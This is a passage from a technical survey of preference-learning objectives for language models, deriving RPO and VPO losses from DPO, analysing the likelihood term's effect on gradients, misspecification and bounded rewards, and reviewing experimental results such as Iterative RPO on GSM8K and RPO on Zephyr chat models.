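The first term is the DPO loss. The second is the average negative log-likelihood of the baseline responses, the same loss developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues named the sum Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The algebra is exact, but it replaces a search over rewards with a search over policies, and the two searches give the same result only if the reward and policy classes match.

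The weight on the likelihood term is ηβ, not η. A developer who adds the SFT loss with weight 1 and sets β = 0.1 has chosen η = 10, while η = 0.005 at the same β means a weight of 0.0005. The derivation also requires the log-probability of a response to be summed over its tokens. Code that averages over tokens instead makes the effective η for a 500-token answer 500 times smaller. Cen and colleagues repeat the derivation with each token as a separate decision and reach the same loss, again with sums.

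### VPO's route: fix the shift first

Cen and colleagues start from the reward instead of a game. Let J_max(r) be the maximum, over all policies, of the expected reward under r minus β times the KL divergence. For fixed data, VPO picks the reward r that minimizes ℓ(r) + α J_max(r), where ℓ(r) is the preference loss summed over the comparisons.

Because of the shift ambiguity, one could lower this objective without limit by subtracting constants from the reward. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reward to average zero under the calibration policy. A single condition on the average over all prompts is enough, rather than one per prompt, because adding f(x) to the reward changes J_max only by the average of f.

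Since J_max(r) = β E[log Z(x)], and since the calibration policy's average reward is zero, subtracting that reward changes nothing:

J_max(r) = E[β log Z(x) − r(x,y′)] = −β E[log(π_r(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))], with y′ drawn from the calibration policy.

(The published derivation loses the β in front of log Z in two intermediate lines, but its final line is correct.) Written in terms of the policy, the offline objective is

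ℓ(β log(π/π_ref)) − αβ E[log π(y′|x)],

again up to a constant. Dividing by N turns ℓ into L and α into α/N, which is η. This is the RPO loss, with the calibration policy in the role of the baseline policy.

The zero-mean condition no longer appears. It can be dropped because it excludes no policy that gives positive probability to every calibration response. We can take such a policy's implicit reward and subtract the reward's average under the calibration policy. The resulting reward satisfies the condition and has the same optimal policy.

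The two routes therefore differ only in where they handle the shift, with RPO doing so in the value and VPO in the class of rewards. Textbook accounts have since moved towards RPO's approach. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, still present VPO with the zero-mean condition. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, drop the condition and subtract the calibration policy's reward from the value. They keep the name VPO and list the paper by Liu and colleagues as concurrent work, but their objective is the one in RPO. The method hasn't become standard everywhere. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more general textbook, the overview of the human-feedback chapter lists DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO as direct methods, but not RPO or VPO.

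In the same week of May 2024, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) used the same log-probability term with the opposite sign to implement optimism. Its online algorithm, XPO, lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy so that the model explores others.

### Two familiar relatives

Before the substitution, the penalty on the reward is β log Z minus an average. Written out, the first part is

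β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

which is a smooth version of a maximum. For the mistaken reward (1, 0.5, 5), it equals 4.77 at β = 0.1 and 2.82 at β = 1. It tends to the maximum of 5 as β shrinks, and to the reference policy's average reward of about 1.2 as β grows. The penalty is thus roughly the highest reward anywhere minus the average reward of the baseline responses.

This loss resembles the one in conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. Conservative Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action from a fixed log. To avoid overrating actions that the log doesn't contain, it adds a penalty equal to the log-sum-exp of the estimated values over all actions, minus their average over the logged actions. Cen and colleagues note the connection and suggest that VPO provides a theoretical foundation for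 conservative methods of this kind. That seems a bit strong, because although the penalties are alike, conservative Q-learning fits observed rewards over many steps, while VPO's guarantees concern linear rewards learned from comparisons.

After the substitution, the penalty is also related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the objective of inverse reinforcement learning as the log-likelihood of demonstrations under π_r, the KL-regularized optimal policy for a candidate reward. The likelihood term in RPO is this objective with the sign reversed and the baseline responses as the demonstrations. One could therefore derive the same loss without pessimism, by fitting a single reward to both comparisons and demonstrations.

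Under this reading, η corresponds to a number of demonstrations. If a joint likelihood counted every comparison and every demonstration once, the weight ηβ would equal the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons. With η = 0.005, β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, the baseline responses together count as much as five demonstrations.

### What each term does to the gradient

For pair i, let wᵢ be the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the opposite label. The gradient of the DPO loss is

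−(β/N) Σᵢ wᵢ [∇log π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) − ∇log π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)],

and the likelihood term adds −ηβ E[∇log π(y′|x)].

Liu and colleagues use this to explain why the KL weight β in DPO is not enough. Because β appears in front of the sum and inside wᵢ, it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. Each pair always pushes towards a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response, with equal weight. Across a whole batch, β also shifts the balance between pairs, so the total gradient can change direction somewhat. The likelihood term adds a gradient in a different direction.

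When the baseline responses are the preferred ones, the two terms combine neatly. A descent step then moves the parameters along

β[(wᵢ + η) ∇log π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) − wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)]

for each pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so wᵢ is 0.5, and with η = 0.005 the preferred response gets only 1% more weight than the rejected one. By the time wᵢ has fallen to 0.005, which requires an implicit reward gap of 5.3, it gets twice as much. A small η therefore acts mainly on pairs that the model already orders correctly, where DPO's own gradient has nearly vanished.

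The direction also matters for responses outside the data. Suppose first that each of the three responses has its own logit, a free parameter that the softmax function uses to compute its probability. Starting from the reference, DPO raises the logit of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. As the gap between the first two grows, the probability of c falls from 0.1 towards zero, and the policy converges to (1, 0, 0), the best possible one. Gradient descent on separate logits therefore avoids the bad minimizers that the DPO loss has here.

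In a network, the same weights produce the logits of a and c, so a step that raises one may raise the other. The DPO loss has no term to counteract this, but the likelihood term does. Its derivative with respect to the logit of c is ηβ(π(c) − π_base(c)), so a descent step pushes that logit down when π(c) is above π_base(c) and up when it is below, though the upward push is not always desirable.

### The three-response example, solved

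In this example one can find the exact minimizer of the combined loss, if the policy may be any distribution over the three responses. Its most striking property holds far more generally: **a response that appears in no comparison gets exactly its baseline probability, for every η above zero.**

To prove it, fix a prompt and let S be the set of its responses that appear in comparisons. Let s be the total probability of S under the policy, and B its total under the baseline. For y in S, write π(y) = s·q(y), where the q(y) sum to one. The DPO loss depends only on ratios of probabilities within S, so multiplying all of them by the same factor changes nothing, and the loss depends on q but not on s. The likelihood term splits accordingly:

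−Σ_y π_base(y) log π(y) = −Σ_{y in S} π_base(y) log q(y) − [B log s + Σ_{y not in S} π_base(y) log π(y)].

The bracket contains every term that involves s or the unseen responses. s and the probabilities of the unseen responses sum to one, as do the baseline weights in front of the logarithms. A weighted sum of logarithms like this is highest when the probabilities equal the weights, so s = B, and π(y) = π_base(y) for every y outside S. A positive η only scales the bracket, so it doesn't change which probabilities maximize it. At η = 0 the bracket disappears, and the unseen responses can have any total probability below one, as with c in the Background.

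With the reference policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) as the baseline, c therefore gets 0.1, and a and b share 0.9. For β = 1, the DPO loss is log(1 + π(b)/π(a)) = log(0.9/π(a)). Adding the likelihood term and dropping constants leaves

−(1 + 0.45η) log π(a) − 0.45η log π(b).

By the same fact about logarithms, π(a) and π(b) are proportional to their coefficients:

π(a) = 0.9(1 + 0.45η)/(1 + 0.9η) and π(b) = 0.9(0.45η)/(1 + 0.9η).

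The annotator's label acts like one extra observation of a, weighed against 0.9η observations from the baseline. When η is large, the baseline outweighs the label and the result is the reference policy. When η is small, the label determines the result almost entirely.

| Baseline | η | Policy (a, b, c) | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2 | (0.61, 0.29, 0.10) | 0.76 |
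| Reference policy | 0.5 | (0.76, 0.14, 0.10) | 0.83 |
| Reference policy | 0.005 | (0.898, 0.002, 0.10) | 0.90 |
| a or b with equal probability | 0.8 | (0.78, 0.22, 0) | 0.89 |
| Preferred responses | any | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

The reference policy earns 0.675. The fourth row repeats the min-max example from the previous section, where the policy gave c a probability of 0.1%. In that example, rewards had to lie between 0 and 5, so no reward could reduce its probability to zero.

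The last row is the case Liu and colleagues use to illustrate RPO. The only preferred response is a, so the loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β) − ηβ log π(a). Neither term can be negative, and both are zero at (1, 0, 0). The coefficient makes no difference because the label and the baseline agree completely.

In the first three rows, η and β together determine how closely the policy follows the label rather than the baseline. With η = 0.5, β = 0.1 and the reference as the baseline, the probability of b drops from 0.14 to about four in a million, because at a low KL weight even a modest difference in reward changes the policy a lot. The probability of c stays at 0.1.

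The number of labels has no effect at a fixed η. Since L is an average, a thousand annotators who all preferred a would produce the same policy as one. This is the reason to lower η as comparisons accumulate.

### What the choice of baseline decides

The result for unseen responses may look odd for a method built on pessimism, because the learner gives c a probability of 10% even though c is the worst response and no data supports it.

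For a single prompt, V(π,r) is the sum of (π(y) − π_base(y))·r(y) over all responses. If the policy gives c more probability than the baseline does, the adversary can lower r(c) without reducing the likelihood, and V falls without limit. If the policy gives c less probability, the adversary can raise r(c) instead, with the same effect on V. The policy prevents this only by giving c exactly the baseline's probability. Pessimism here means not departing from the baseline in either direction without evidence. It means avoiding untested responses only if the baseline avoids them.

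Cen and colleagues and Chi and colleagues both describe the term as a pull towards the calibration policy. Up to a constant, E[−log π(y′|x)] is KL(π_base‖π), so the final loss contains a KL divergence in the opposite order from the original penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). The order matters because KL(π_base‖π) is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the baseline might write, but increases only slightly when the policy adds a small amount of probability elsewhere.

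The two usual baselines lead to quite different behaviour:

- **Reference policy.** The model keeps its old habits wherever the comparisons are silent, bad ones included. Developers also have to sample responses from the reference model to estimate the term, although they can do so once, before training.
- **Preferred responses.** The model concentrates on what annotators chose, and in the unrestricted problem every other response outside the comparisons gets zero. The term needs no new samples, since the responses are already in each training batch. Cen and colleagues note that this choice comes close to DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024 to stop DPO from making preferred answers less likely.

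According to the theory, the second option is better when the reference policy often gives answers unlike those in the data. Liu and colleagues require the data to cover at least the baseline. In the example, if the reference is the baseline, the value of always answering a includes the term 0.1(r(a) − r(c)), which no comparison tests. That policy's coverage coefficient is then infinite, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The coefficient stays finite if the baseline never answers c.

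Imitating preferred responses also has a limitation, which does not show in the example because it has only one label. Suppose four annotators compare a and b, and three of them prefer a. The preferred responses then form the baseline (0.75, 0.25, 0). At β = 1, the DPO loss alone also favours a over b by three to one, so η again makes no difference. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss alone favours a by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to one, while the likelihood term still favours it by three to one. With η = 1, the probability of a in the solution is about 93%. The likelihood term now lowers the probability of the better response, because a quarter of its examples are answers that most annotators rejected.

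When learners can request new comparisons, the choice of baseline affects exploration instead. Chen and colleagues give a regret bound for online VPO with a fixed calibration policy. The bound grows with the largest ratio between the probabilities that the calibration and reference policies give to a response, which is a reason to keep the two policies close. It also contains a factor of exp(R/β), where R limits the size of the reward parameters. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. They describe a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) that uses the current policy as the calibration policy in each round, so the next policy moves away from what the model already does. For problems with finitely many responses, this removes the exponential factor, but regret then grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds, which is close to √T for β = 0.1 and about T^0.67 for β = 1.

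The exact solution is of little use for a language model trained on a fixed dataset. Preference datasets often have one pair of responses per prompt, and each response may have a probability as small as e^(−100) under the reference policy. With the reference as the baseline, the exact minimizer leaves the pair's total probability unchanged and only redistributes it between the two responses, so a user would never notice the training. With preferred responses as the baseline, the minimizer repeats the preferred response word for word on every training prompt. The comparisons don't affect either minimizer on prompts outside the dataset. Anything else a trained model learns comes from its weights tying the probabilities of different responses together, which the derivation leaves out.

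## 2024–2026: what the policy class must contain, and where exactness is lost

The shared weights that let a network generalize also limit which policies its architecture can represent, so training it on the RPO loss amounts to a search over the rewards those policies express. The guarantees assume that these rewards include the true one, and also assume a convex class, bounded rewards, an exact average over the baseline, prescribed coefficients and a complete minimization. Training departs from most of these assumptions, and some departures matter more than others.

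### Matching the reward and policy classes

Searching over policies gives the same result as searching over rewards if the policy class consists of exactly the optimal policies π_r for the rewards in the reward class. Two conditions must hold:

- The policy class contains π_r for every reward r in the reward class. Otherwise the search misses some rewards.
- The implicit reward of every policy in the class equals some reward in the reward class, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Otherwise the search includes rewards that the theory excluded.

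Liu and colleagues let the learner choose any distribution over the responses that the reference policy can produce. They switch to the weights of a network only in the last step. One can restore the match between the reward and policy classes by defining the reward class as the set of implicit rewards that the network can express. Realizability then requires that some setting of the network's weights give the optimal policy for the true reward r\*.

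Xie and colleagues assume this explicitly for XPO and call it policy realizability. They note that it is equivalent to a form of reward realizability, because β log(π/π_ref) for the optimal policy equals r\* minus a function of the prompt. They also assume that, for some constant V_max, |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V_max/β for every policy in the class and every response.

A network is unlikely to satisfy realizability exactly, but the proof of the 1/√N guarantee tolerates a small error. Suppose the class contains a reward r̄ that gets every difference between two responses right to within ε. One can repeat the proof with r̄ wherever it needs a member of the class. For large N, this adds about

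ε + ε²/(8η)

to the bound on the gap. The first part is the error in the learned policy's value. The second arises because the expected preference loss of r̄ may exceed that of r\* by up to ε²/8, and the penalized score divides the loss by η. With η = 0.005, an error of ε = 0.2 adds 1.2 to the bound.

The theorem sets η proportional to 1/√N, so the second part grows like √N. If the class is misspecified, lowering η as comparisons accumulate eventually weakens the guarantee. The damage from misspecification is bounded in principle, but developers can't measure ε because it must hold for all responses, including those nobody has compared.

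### An answer that depends on which pairs were compared

Misspecification also changes what the model learns from the comparisons. Suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. If the network has a single weight t and its implicit rewards are t·(1, 0, −1) up to a shift, it can't raise a above b without lowering c below b by the same amount.

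If annotators compare only a with b, the true difference is 1, so with unlimited data DPO learns t = 1. If they compare only b with c, the true difference is 0 and DPO learns t = 0. The table also gives the KL-regularized value of each policy, which is its true expected reward minus its KL divergence from the reference.

| Pairs compared | t | Policy (a, b, c) | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|
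| a with b | 1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | 0.40 |
| b with c | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| Both, equally often | 0.47 | (0.50, 0.31, 0.19) | 0.43 |
| Best policy in the class | 0.60 | (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) | 0.43 |

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove the general result. With unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward r that minimizes

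Σ n(y,y′) · KL(P\*(y beats y′) ‖ P_r(y beats y′)),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses, n(y,y′) is the number of times annotators compared the pair, and P\* and P_r are the win probabilities under r\* and r. If the class contains r\*, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, some errors are unavoidable, and the counts determine where DPO makes them.

The result can be worse than no training. In an example from the same paper, the true rewards of three responses are (2, 3, 1), the reference is uniform, and the implicit rewards can only be multiples of (1, −1, 0). If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns the reward (1, −1, 0), which matches the true gap of 1 between those two but ranks the second response, the best one, last. With β = 1, that response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the expected reward falls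 from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all comparisons are instead between the first two responses, DPO makes the best response more likely, and the expected reward rises to 2.20.

Gopalan and colleagues prove this for large β, using a linear approximation to the implicit rewards. In this example the implicit rewards lie exactly on a line, so the failure occurs for every β. Neither scarce data nor poor optimization causes it. Since the reference is uniform, no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as it is under the reference.

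The likelihood term doesn't correct this kind of error. The earlier one-weight network shows this, with equal numbers of a–b and b–c comparisons and the preferred responses as the baseline. Annotators prefer a in 37% of all comparisons, b in 38% and c in 25%. With η = 1, adding the likelihood term lowers t from 0.47 to 0.25, further from the best value of 0.60. The term protects against uncertainty about rewards that the data don't determine, but here the data would determine every reward difference if the network could represent the answer.

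### Is a separate reward model safer?

Ordinary RLHF needs both a suitable reward model class and a suitable policy class. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, by Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), compares RLHF with DPO by KL-regularized value under r\*, assuming both have unlimited data and perfect optimization.

| | Reward class contains r\* | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
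| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

In the lower left cell, RLHF learns r\* exactly and then finds the best policy the network can represent, which is t = 0.60 in the example above. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be a different policy. Shi and colleagues also show that collecting new comparisons during training does not necessarily close the gap. In the upper right cell, DPO has the advantage because RLHF loses information when it fits a reward model that is too simple.

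For language models the lower left cell is probably the more relevant one. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to assign a probability to each token before the rest of the response exists. Shi and colleagues write the ideal adjustment to a token's log-probability as q/β, where q is the reward at the last token and, at earlier ones,

q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)], with the next token drawn from the reference policy.

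To get the first token right, the policy must account for how good the reference model's possible continuations are. Even if the reward depends on a few simple features, q may be complicated because it also depends on the reference model's behaviour.

This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With N comparisons, an explicit reward model can reach a squared error of order (k log d)/N, while DPO's implicit reward has a squared error of at least order d/N. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the first is about one fourteenth of the second, ignoring constants. However, the lower bound for DPO holds only when N is at least about d², and reaching the smaller error requires an estimator restricted to k features, which is generally hard to compute. For a more practical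 estimator, they prove an error bound of order √((k log d)/N), which is larger than d/N when N is above d². They therefore don't prove that an easily trained reward model would beat DPO.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than an online version of DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last layers of the reward model, online DPO did better. The experiments used small models and three random seeds, but the results agree with the table.

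A developer can avoid the restriction to implicit rewards by stopping the derivation before the policy replaces the reward. They then train a separate reward model with the value penalty and optimize a policy against it. This requires sampling from a policy during training, which the single loss was meant to avoid.

### Repairing the implicit reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the single stage. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra number δ(x,y) and adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. The extra numbers account for the part of the true reward that the network can't express. They must satisfy

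E[δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0, with y drawn from the reference policy,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the network's weights. Near the reference policy, a reward of this kind has no effect on which policy in the class is best, so removing it after training does no harm.

In the one-weight example, the condition requires a and c to have the same δ. The true rewards (1, 0, 0) then split into 0.5·(1, 0, −1) and δ = (0.5, 0, 0.5), so AuxDPO finds t = 0.5 from any dataset that contains both a–b and b–c comparisons, in any proportion. With only one kind of pair, many combinations of t and δ fit equally well. The best t is actually 0.60. AuxDPO misses it because it relies on a linear approximation around the reference, which is also why the proof requires a large β. In this example the approximation lowers the regularized value by only 0.002.

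Language models raise a more serious problem. In theory, many choices of δ satisfy the condition because there are far more possible responses than weights. But the training loss estimates the condition from the responses in the dataset, which are far fewer than the weights. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 60,000 comparisons has 120,000 response gradients in 8 billion dimensions. If those gradients are linearly independent, as one would expect, only δ = 0 satisfies the estimated condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. In practice, the loss penalizes violations of the condition with an adjustable coefficient, so δ can still differ from zero, but the theory doesn't describe the effect of δ in that case.

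Still, the reported gains are large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 33% after DPO-Positive, a close relative of RPO, and 39% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's extra numbers may help for a reason other than misspecification, such as by absorbing labels that the network would otherwise have to fit.

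### From linear rewards to networks

Swapping the maximum and the minimum is exact for convex reward classes, so it matters which policies have a convex set of implicit rewards. Log-linear policies do. They have the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θᵀφ(x,y)/β),

where φ is a fixed feature vector, and their implicit reward is θᵀφ up to a shift. If the weights θ range over a convex set, nothing is lost at this step.

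For these policies, the RPO loss is also convex in θ, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The likelihood term contributes −θᵀφ/β plus log Z, and both are convex. With the opposite sign, the log Z term becomes concave, and Xie and colleagues note that the XPO loss is non-convex even for log-linear policies unless β is large. The plus sign therefore makes the final loss easier to minimize, although it made the theory harder by creating a max-min problem.

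Language models aren't log-linear in this sense, even if developers train only the last layer. Each token has its own normalizing constant, which depends on the tokens before it and so differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose responses have two tokens, each A or B, with a uniform reference and β = 1. The policy adds a single weight θ to the logit of A at the first position, and at the second position only if the first token was A. Averaging the implicit rewards of the policies with θ = 2 and θ = −2 gives AA and AB the same value, 0.43 below that of BB. But the only policy in the class that gives AA and AB the same reward has θ = 0, and it gives all four responses the same reward. So no policy in the class has the average as its implicit reward, even though the logits are linear in θ.

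For a network close to its starting point, the problem is smaller. Gopalan and colleagues show that for large β the implicit reward is approximately

β ∇log π_ref(y|x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the initial setting of the weights. This is linear in θ, so the class is approximately convex and the swap approximately exact. Their result doesn't say whether a β of 0.1 is large enough for a particular network, so for ordinary training runs the size of this loss remains unknown.

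### Bounded rewards and unbounded policies

The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes rewards between 0 and R. The normalizing sum Z(x) then lies between 1 and e^(R/β), so

−R/β ≤ log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ≤ R/β.

This is Xie and colleagues' condition on the log-ratios with V_max = R. But if the policy can be any distribution and the baseline consists of preferred responses, the exact minimizer gives zero probability to every response outside the dataset. Its log-ratios there are minus infinity, so it violates the condition for every R.

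In the three-response example from the Background, with a as the baseline and β = 1, imposing the bound with R = 5 changes the policy only slightly, from (1, 0, 0) to (0.992, 0.007, 0.001). The minimizing reward is then (5, 0, 0).

The bound has a large effect for long responses. Suppose each response's reward can be set independently, and a preferred response has probability e^(−100) under the reference policy. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the log-ratio can't exceed 50, so the response's probability can rise to at most e^(−50), and a user would never see it. Without the bound, the policy memorizes the response word for word, as described earlier.

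A developer could remove this departure by penalizing large log-ratios during training to enforce a bound. But a bound that allows useful changes may make the guarantee too weak to be useful. To let the response in the example reach a probability near one, R must be about 10, and the factor κ that converts errors in win probabilities into errors in rewards is then about 22,000. Xie and colleagues separate the two roles of R in their bound for XPO, which grows exponentially with the range of the true reward but only polynomially with V_max, the range of the implicit rewards. They describe V_max as measurable in practice. One can measure log-ratios on sampled responses, but the assumption covers every possible response, including rare ones.

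### Using the preferred responses twice

In the theory, the baseline is a fixed distribution and the value term is an exact expectation over it. In practice, developers often average over the preferred responses in the same comparisons they use for the preference loss. Cen and colleagues require a calibration policy fixed independently of the algorithm, and they call preferred responses a "heuristic choice". Liu and colleagues explicitly allow this choice in their theory.

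The choice is consistent with a fixed baseline because the probability that a given response wins a comparison depends on how the developers collected responses and on what annotators like, but not on the learner. The preferred responses in the dataset are a sample from this distribution, so the only difference is that an average over N examples replaces the expectation.

Its cost is easy to bound for a finite class of K rewards. Take the average over prompts as exact and follow the proof of the theorem with the sample average in place of the expectation. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean, the bound on the gap rises by at most

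R√(2 log(K/δ)/N),

with an additional failure probability of δ. For a million rewards, R = 5, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, this is 0.29. The inequality holds for all K rewards at once, and the argument doesn't require the sample to be independent of the preference loss. Using the same labels twice therefore leaves the 1/√N rate intact. (If every response has a free reward, K is infinite and the bound doesn't apply, which is consistent with the memorization above.)

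Reusing the chosen responses as the baseline makes the method more sensitive to individual labels. If the annotator picks the worse response, the DPO loss raises its probability, and the likelihood term raises it again. The DPO effect fades once the model has fitted the label, but the likelihood effect continues. The likelihood effect is weak at η = 0.005 and dominates at η = 10. Developers can avoid the reuse by taking baseline responses from a separate set of good answers, although the comparisons must still cover that baseline.

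### Tuned coefficients and unfinished training

Liu and colleagues tuned η instead of using the theorem's formula, and Cen and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set.

Tuning doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The proof has only one probabilistic step, the inequality that relates a reward's preference loss to its typical error on the data. Neither η nor β appears in it, so when the inequality holds, the bound

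C²η/(8m²) + 3 log(K/δ)/(ηN) + β KL(π)

applies to every choice of the two coefficients at once, even if the developer made the choice after looking at the data. The loss from tuning is therefore bounded, but for realistic settings the bound says nothing. With R = 5, C = 1 and η = 0.005, the first term is about 14 even if m is the exact minimum slope, and the gap can't exceed 5.

The last term shows how a large β weakens the guarantee. If the comparison policy always gives one particular response to each prompt, and that response has probability e^(−100) under the reference, its KL divergence from the reference is 100. With 60,000 comparisons, the theorem's β of 1/√N is about 0.004 and the term is 0.41. With β = 0.1 the term is 10, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything relative to that policy. A larger β may still be sensible in practice, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference,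 where the linear approximation is more accurate.

All these results describe the minimizer of the loss, and training a language model usually stops well before reaching it. For a convex class, the earlier bound ε/(ηβ), where ε is now the error in the objective, limits how far the trained policy can be from the max-min policy. But nobody knows the minimum of the loss for a large network, so ε is unknown too.

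Stopping early also limits the likelihood term's effect. A small η matters mainly on pairs that the model already orders with near certainty, and a short run may produce few of these. If η = 0.005 and the model typically still gives the opposite label a probability of 0.2 when training ends, the term adds only 2.5% to DPO's push on the preferred response.

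## 2024–2026: experiments with the likelihood term

Developers added a likelihood term to DPO to keep preferred answers from becoming less likely, before anyone derived the term from a worst-case problem.

### Practice before the theory

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in February 2024. Its penalty applies only while the model gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference policy does, whereas the likelihood term in RPO always applies. Results for one loss are therefore only indirect evidence about the other. DPO-Positive beat DPO in Gopalan and colleagues' MMLU-Pro test.

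Two months later, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained models with and without the plain likelihood term. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. Solutions with the right final answer counted as preferred and the others as rejected. The human-written solution also counted as preferred, in case the model never got the problem right. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The loss was DPO with β = 0.1, plus α times the negative log-likelihood of the preferred solution divided by its length in tokens. They tried values of α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1.

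| Training on the first round of solutions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO only | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO plus the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions, then DPO plus the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so the 11.3-point difference between DPO with and without the term is about six standard errors. The combined loss gained 17.5 points, slightly more than the sum of the gains from imitation (9.6) and DPO (6.2). Running the two stages one after the other produced a much smaller gain. In this experiment, then, a better starting point could not replace having the term present during preference training.

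Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the training solutions. Under DPO alone, the preferred solutions became less likely, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. With the likelihood term, they became more likely. The preference loss kept widening the gap between preferred and rejected solutions in all four runs, with or without the likelihood term. Fine-tuning alone raised the log-probabilities of the rejected solutions almost as much as those of the preferred ones.

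Three more rounds, each with fresh solutions from the latest model, brought accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the data in the first round gave only 74.8%, so the fresh solutions mattered. The full procedure also raised accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a set of harder math problems. But those figures reflect the whole procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of the term.

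The GSM8K comparison is the clearest evidence that the likelihood term can matter a lot. But it is a favourable case, because every preferred solution had passed a check of its final answer. In chat data, a preferred response was only judged better than one other response, and both may be poor, so it is less clear that the model should imitate it.

### RPO on two chat models

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on chat data with two models of about 7 billion parameters, following the recipes for the released models Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. In the first set-up, the reference policy was a fine-tuned Mistral model and the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. In the second, the reference policy was a fine-tuned Gemma model and the roughly 7,000 comparisons came from several public datasets. For each set-up, they trained one model with DPO and one with RPO,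 keeping β, the batch size and the learning rate the same. They used the preferred responses as the baseline responses.

The paper twice gives the likelihood coefficient η as 0.005. Its table of training settings also has a row called "eta", with 0.01 for the Mistral set-up and 0.05 for the Gemma set-up, but this is almost certainly "beta" with its first letter missing. The table is meant to list the settings other than η, it has no row for β, and its values come from a handbook of DPO recipes, where η has no role. A later table, which covers both DPO and RPO runs, has the same row with a value of 0.5, while the text gives the likelihood coefficient in those runs as 0.2. With η at 0.005, the formula for the loss gives the likelihood term a weight ηβ of 0.00005 for Mistral and 0.00025 for Gemma.

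GPT-4 then compared answers to 200 prompts that had not been used to choose η. Liu and colleagues discarded unusable judgements, which left 150 comparisons per set-up. RPO beat DPO by 56 to 44 for Mistral and by 54 to 46 for Gemma.

With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points (slightly less here, because the reported percentages imply that a tie counts as half a win). The 95% intervals are about 48% to 64% and 46% to 62%, so both include 50%. Pooling the two set-ups gives a win rate of 55% with a standard error of 2.9 points. If the two methods were equally good, a pooled result at least this far from 50% would occur about 8% of the time.

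The other results support the same conclusion. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers to 805 questions beat those of an earlier GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| | Mistral: reference | DPO | RPO | Gemma: reference | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
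| MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 4.7% | 17.3% | 21.0% | 4.6% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Win rate against the reference | – | 77.3% | 79.0% | – | 67.3% | 71.7% |

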